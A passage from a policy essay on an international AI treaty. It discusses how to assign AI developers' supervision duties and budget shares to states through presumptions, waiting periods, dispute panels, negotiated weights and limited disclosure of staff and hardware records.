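Two supervisors might also each leave the work to the other. To prevent this, the treaty could name a lead state for each developer to receive its reports and plan joint inspections. The other states would keep their duties. If a small state lacked qualified inspectors, it could ask the International AI Organization in the 2023 scheme to monitor companies, while keeping the power to punish them. The common budget could pay for this monitoring, so that hosting a laboratory did not exhaust a small regulator's funds.

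### A presumption that states can rebut

Officials could presume that a developer's whole score belongs to the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so that they don't have to count chips and researchers for every company in the world. If nobody controls the developer, the score could go to the state where the developer itself has its headquarters. A state, a developer or the treaty's staff could rebut the presumption by showing that a substantial part of the activity is elsewhere, for example at least 10 percent of the research staff or chip-hours.

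In the example, the presumption assigns all of Developer 1 to B and all of Developer 2 to D. By proving where the staff and machines are, B could cut what it owes from $120 million to $78 million, and D could cut its bill from $80 million to $35 million. Developer 3 needs no investigation because the presumption is already correct.

The parent's state is a good starting point because its government can order the parent to hand over records for the whole group. If the presumption had favored the state of registration, A would have had to prove how many machines Developer 1 uses in B. The drawback is that B and its company would both gain by exaggerating the number of researchers in A. But every exaggeration would increase A's share, so A has good reason to check. That safeguard fails if the exaggerated share goes to a non-member, so the treaty's staff would have to check those claims.

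### Moving to a cheaper state

A waiting period would give a developer or its home state less reason to arrange a move just before the bills are due. Suppose Developer 1 moves all its hardware from B to C. With equal weights, B's share of the developer falls from 65 percent to 20 percent, or from 39 units to 12, and C gains 27. The treaty could phase in this change over twelve months. After four months, a third of it would count, so B would have 30 units, C would have 9 and A would still have 21.

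The right length for the waiting period is a guess, but construction times offer some guidance. Finke recommends four months' notice before a state leaves a treaty that limits AI training, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A waiting period shorter than four months would do little to discourage a developer that had spent longer than that preparing its move. A waiting period of several years would hold B responsible for a developer that had really left.

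The delay should apply only to payments. C's duty to supervise should begin when the first machines arrive, and B's should continue until C has issued a licence and B has no other tie to the developer. The treaty should also exempt researchers who choose to change jobs themselves, so that B has no extra reason to stop them from leaving.

### Who settles disputes?

States will disagree about whether a laboratory does AI research, who really controls a parent company and whether a move is genuine. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues commits its parties to a dispute resolution process, but its Executive Council could not settle a dispute between the United States and China, because it decides by consensus and they are its only initial members.

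A panel of three would avoid that deadlock. Each side could choose one member, and the chair could be drawn by lot from a list the parties had agreed in advance. The panel would decide facts, such as the number of researchers in A, but could not change the weights. The shares it assigned for each developer would have to add up to 1, so it could not please both sides by leaving part of the score unassigned. Until the panel decided, the states would pay according to the presumption, and all of them would keep supervising the developer. They would settle any difference in payments after the decision.

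Powerful states may still ignore a ruling. Refusing to pay $42 million does limited harm. If a state refuses to supervise a laboratory, the other states tied to the developer still have their own duties and powers, but these may not be enough if the refusing state has all the machines.

### Is this too complicated?

A rule with shares, presumptions and waiting periods would need far more paperwork than a register of companies. Lawyers would look for gaps between its parts, and a small state might not be able to follow the calculations for large developers.

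However, most of the complexity would come from a few cases. A treaty might cover a few dozen developers, and the risk from those that work in one country would not need to be divided among states. For the others, officials would need two sets of percentages, one for staff and one for hardware.

Rounding each state's share would be less tedious than using exact shares, but it would give states more to argue about. If officials rounded to the nearest quarter, A's 35 percent of Developer 1 would become 25 percent, or 15 units. If the proportion of staff in A then rose from 60 to 66 percent, A's share would be 38 percent, which rounds to 50 percent, or 30 units. A few dozen staff transfers could therefore double the number of units assigned to A for the developer.

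If the budget is small, the parties might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble and divide the budget largely by national income, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do. The supervision duties would not change.

### Bargaining over the weights

No experiment shows that staff should get half the weight, so negotiators would choose the weight that suited them. In the example, each increase of 0.1 in the staff weight moves 3 units from B to A and 1.5 from C to D. Governments can calculate these shifts before negotiations begin. In shipping, negotiators failed for thirty years to agree on how to divide emissions.

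Choosing the activity rule at least narrows the dispute. Under that rule, A's total ranges from 6 to 36 units depending on the weight, whereas the choice between registration and controller moves it between 60 and 0. The parties could fix the weight for five years and then review it. Finke notes that a fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but gives interested groups a date to organise their lobbying around. The old weight could stay in force until the parties agreed on a new one, so that a failed review would not leave the treaty without a formula.

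Another advantage of the mixed design is that supervision doesn't depend on the weights, so states could begin to license laboratories and inspect data centres while they were still arguing about the bill. The shipping negotiators had no such fallback within their own talks.

### How much would states have to reveal?

Rival governments may object that records of staff and hardware are valuable intelligence. A list of data centres shows how much AI training a country can do, and a list of researchers shows whom to recruit or threaten. Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, partly because they expect some states to use monitoring to learn about their rivals' best companies.

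Applying the attribution rule requires much less information than inspecting a developer. To calculate B's share of Developer 1, the treaty's staff need to know only that 40 percent of its researchers and 90 percent of its hardware are in B. They do not need names, and they can keep the totals confidential. Somebody still has to check the percentages against the company's records, and A would probably not trust an auditor from B. A joint team could examine the records at the company's offices and take away only the result.

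How intrusive this seems depends on what else the parties have accepted. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would give the technical body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list locations and, where available, serial numbers, but not who rents the chips, so officials would also need usage reports from data centres. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site. Counting researchers may be manageable too, since by the draft's estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research it restricts.

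In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would require still more openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Governments that agreed to that much transparency would have no reason to hide a percentage.

Governments that agreed to much less could still use the presumption. If B considered the location of Developer 1's machines too sensitive to disclose, it could decline to rebut the presumption and pay for all 60 units. This would cost B an extra $42 million a year, which a large state might accept to keep the location secret. A secret military laboratory is easy to attribute because it has only one possible state, but other governments may not know that it exists or what score to give it.
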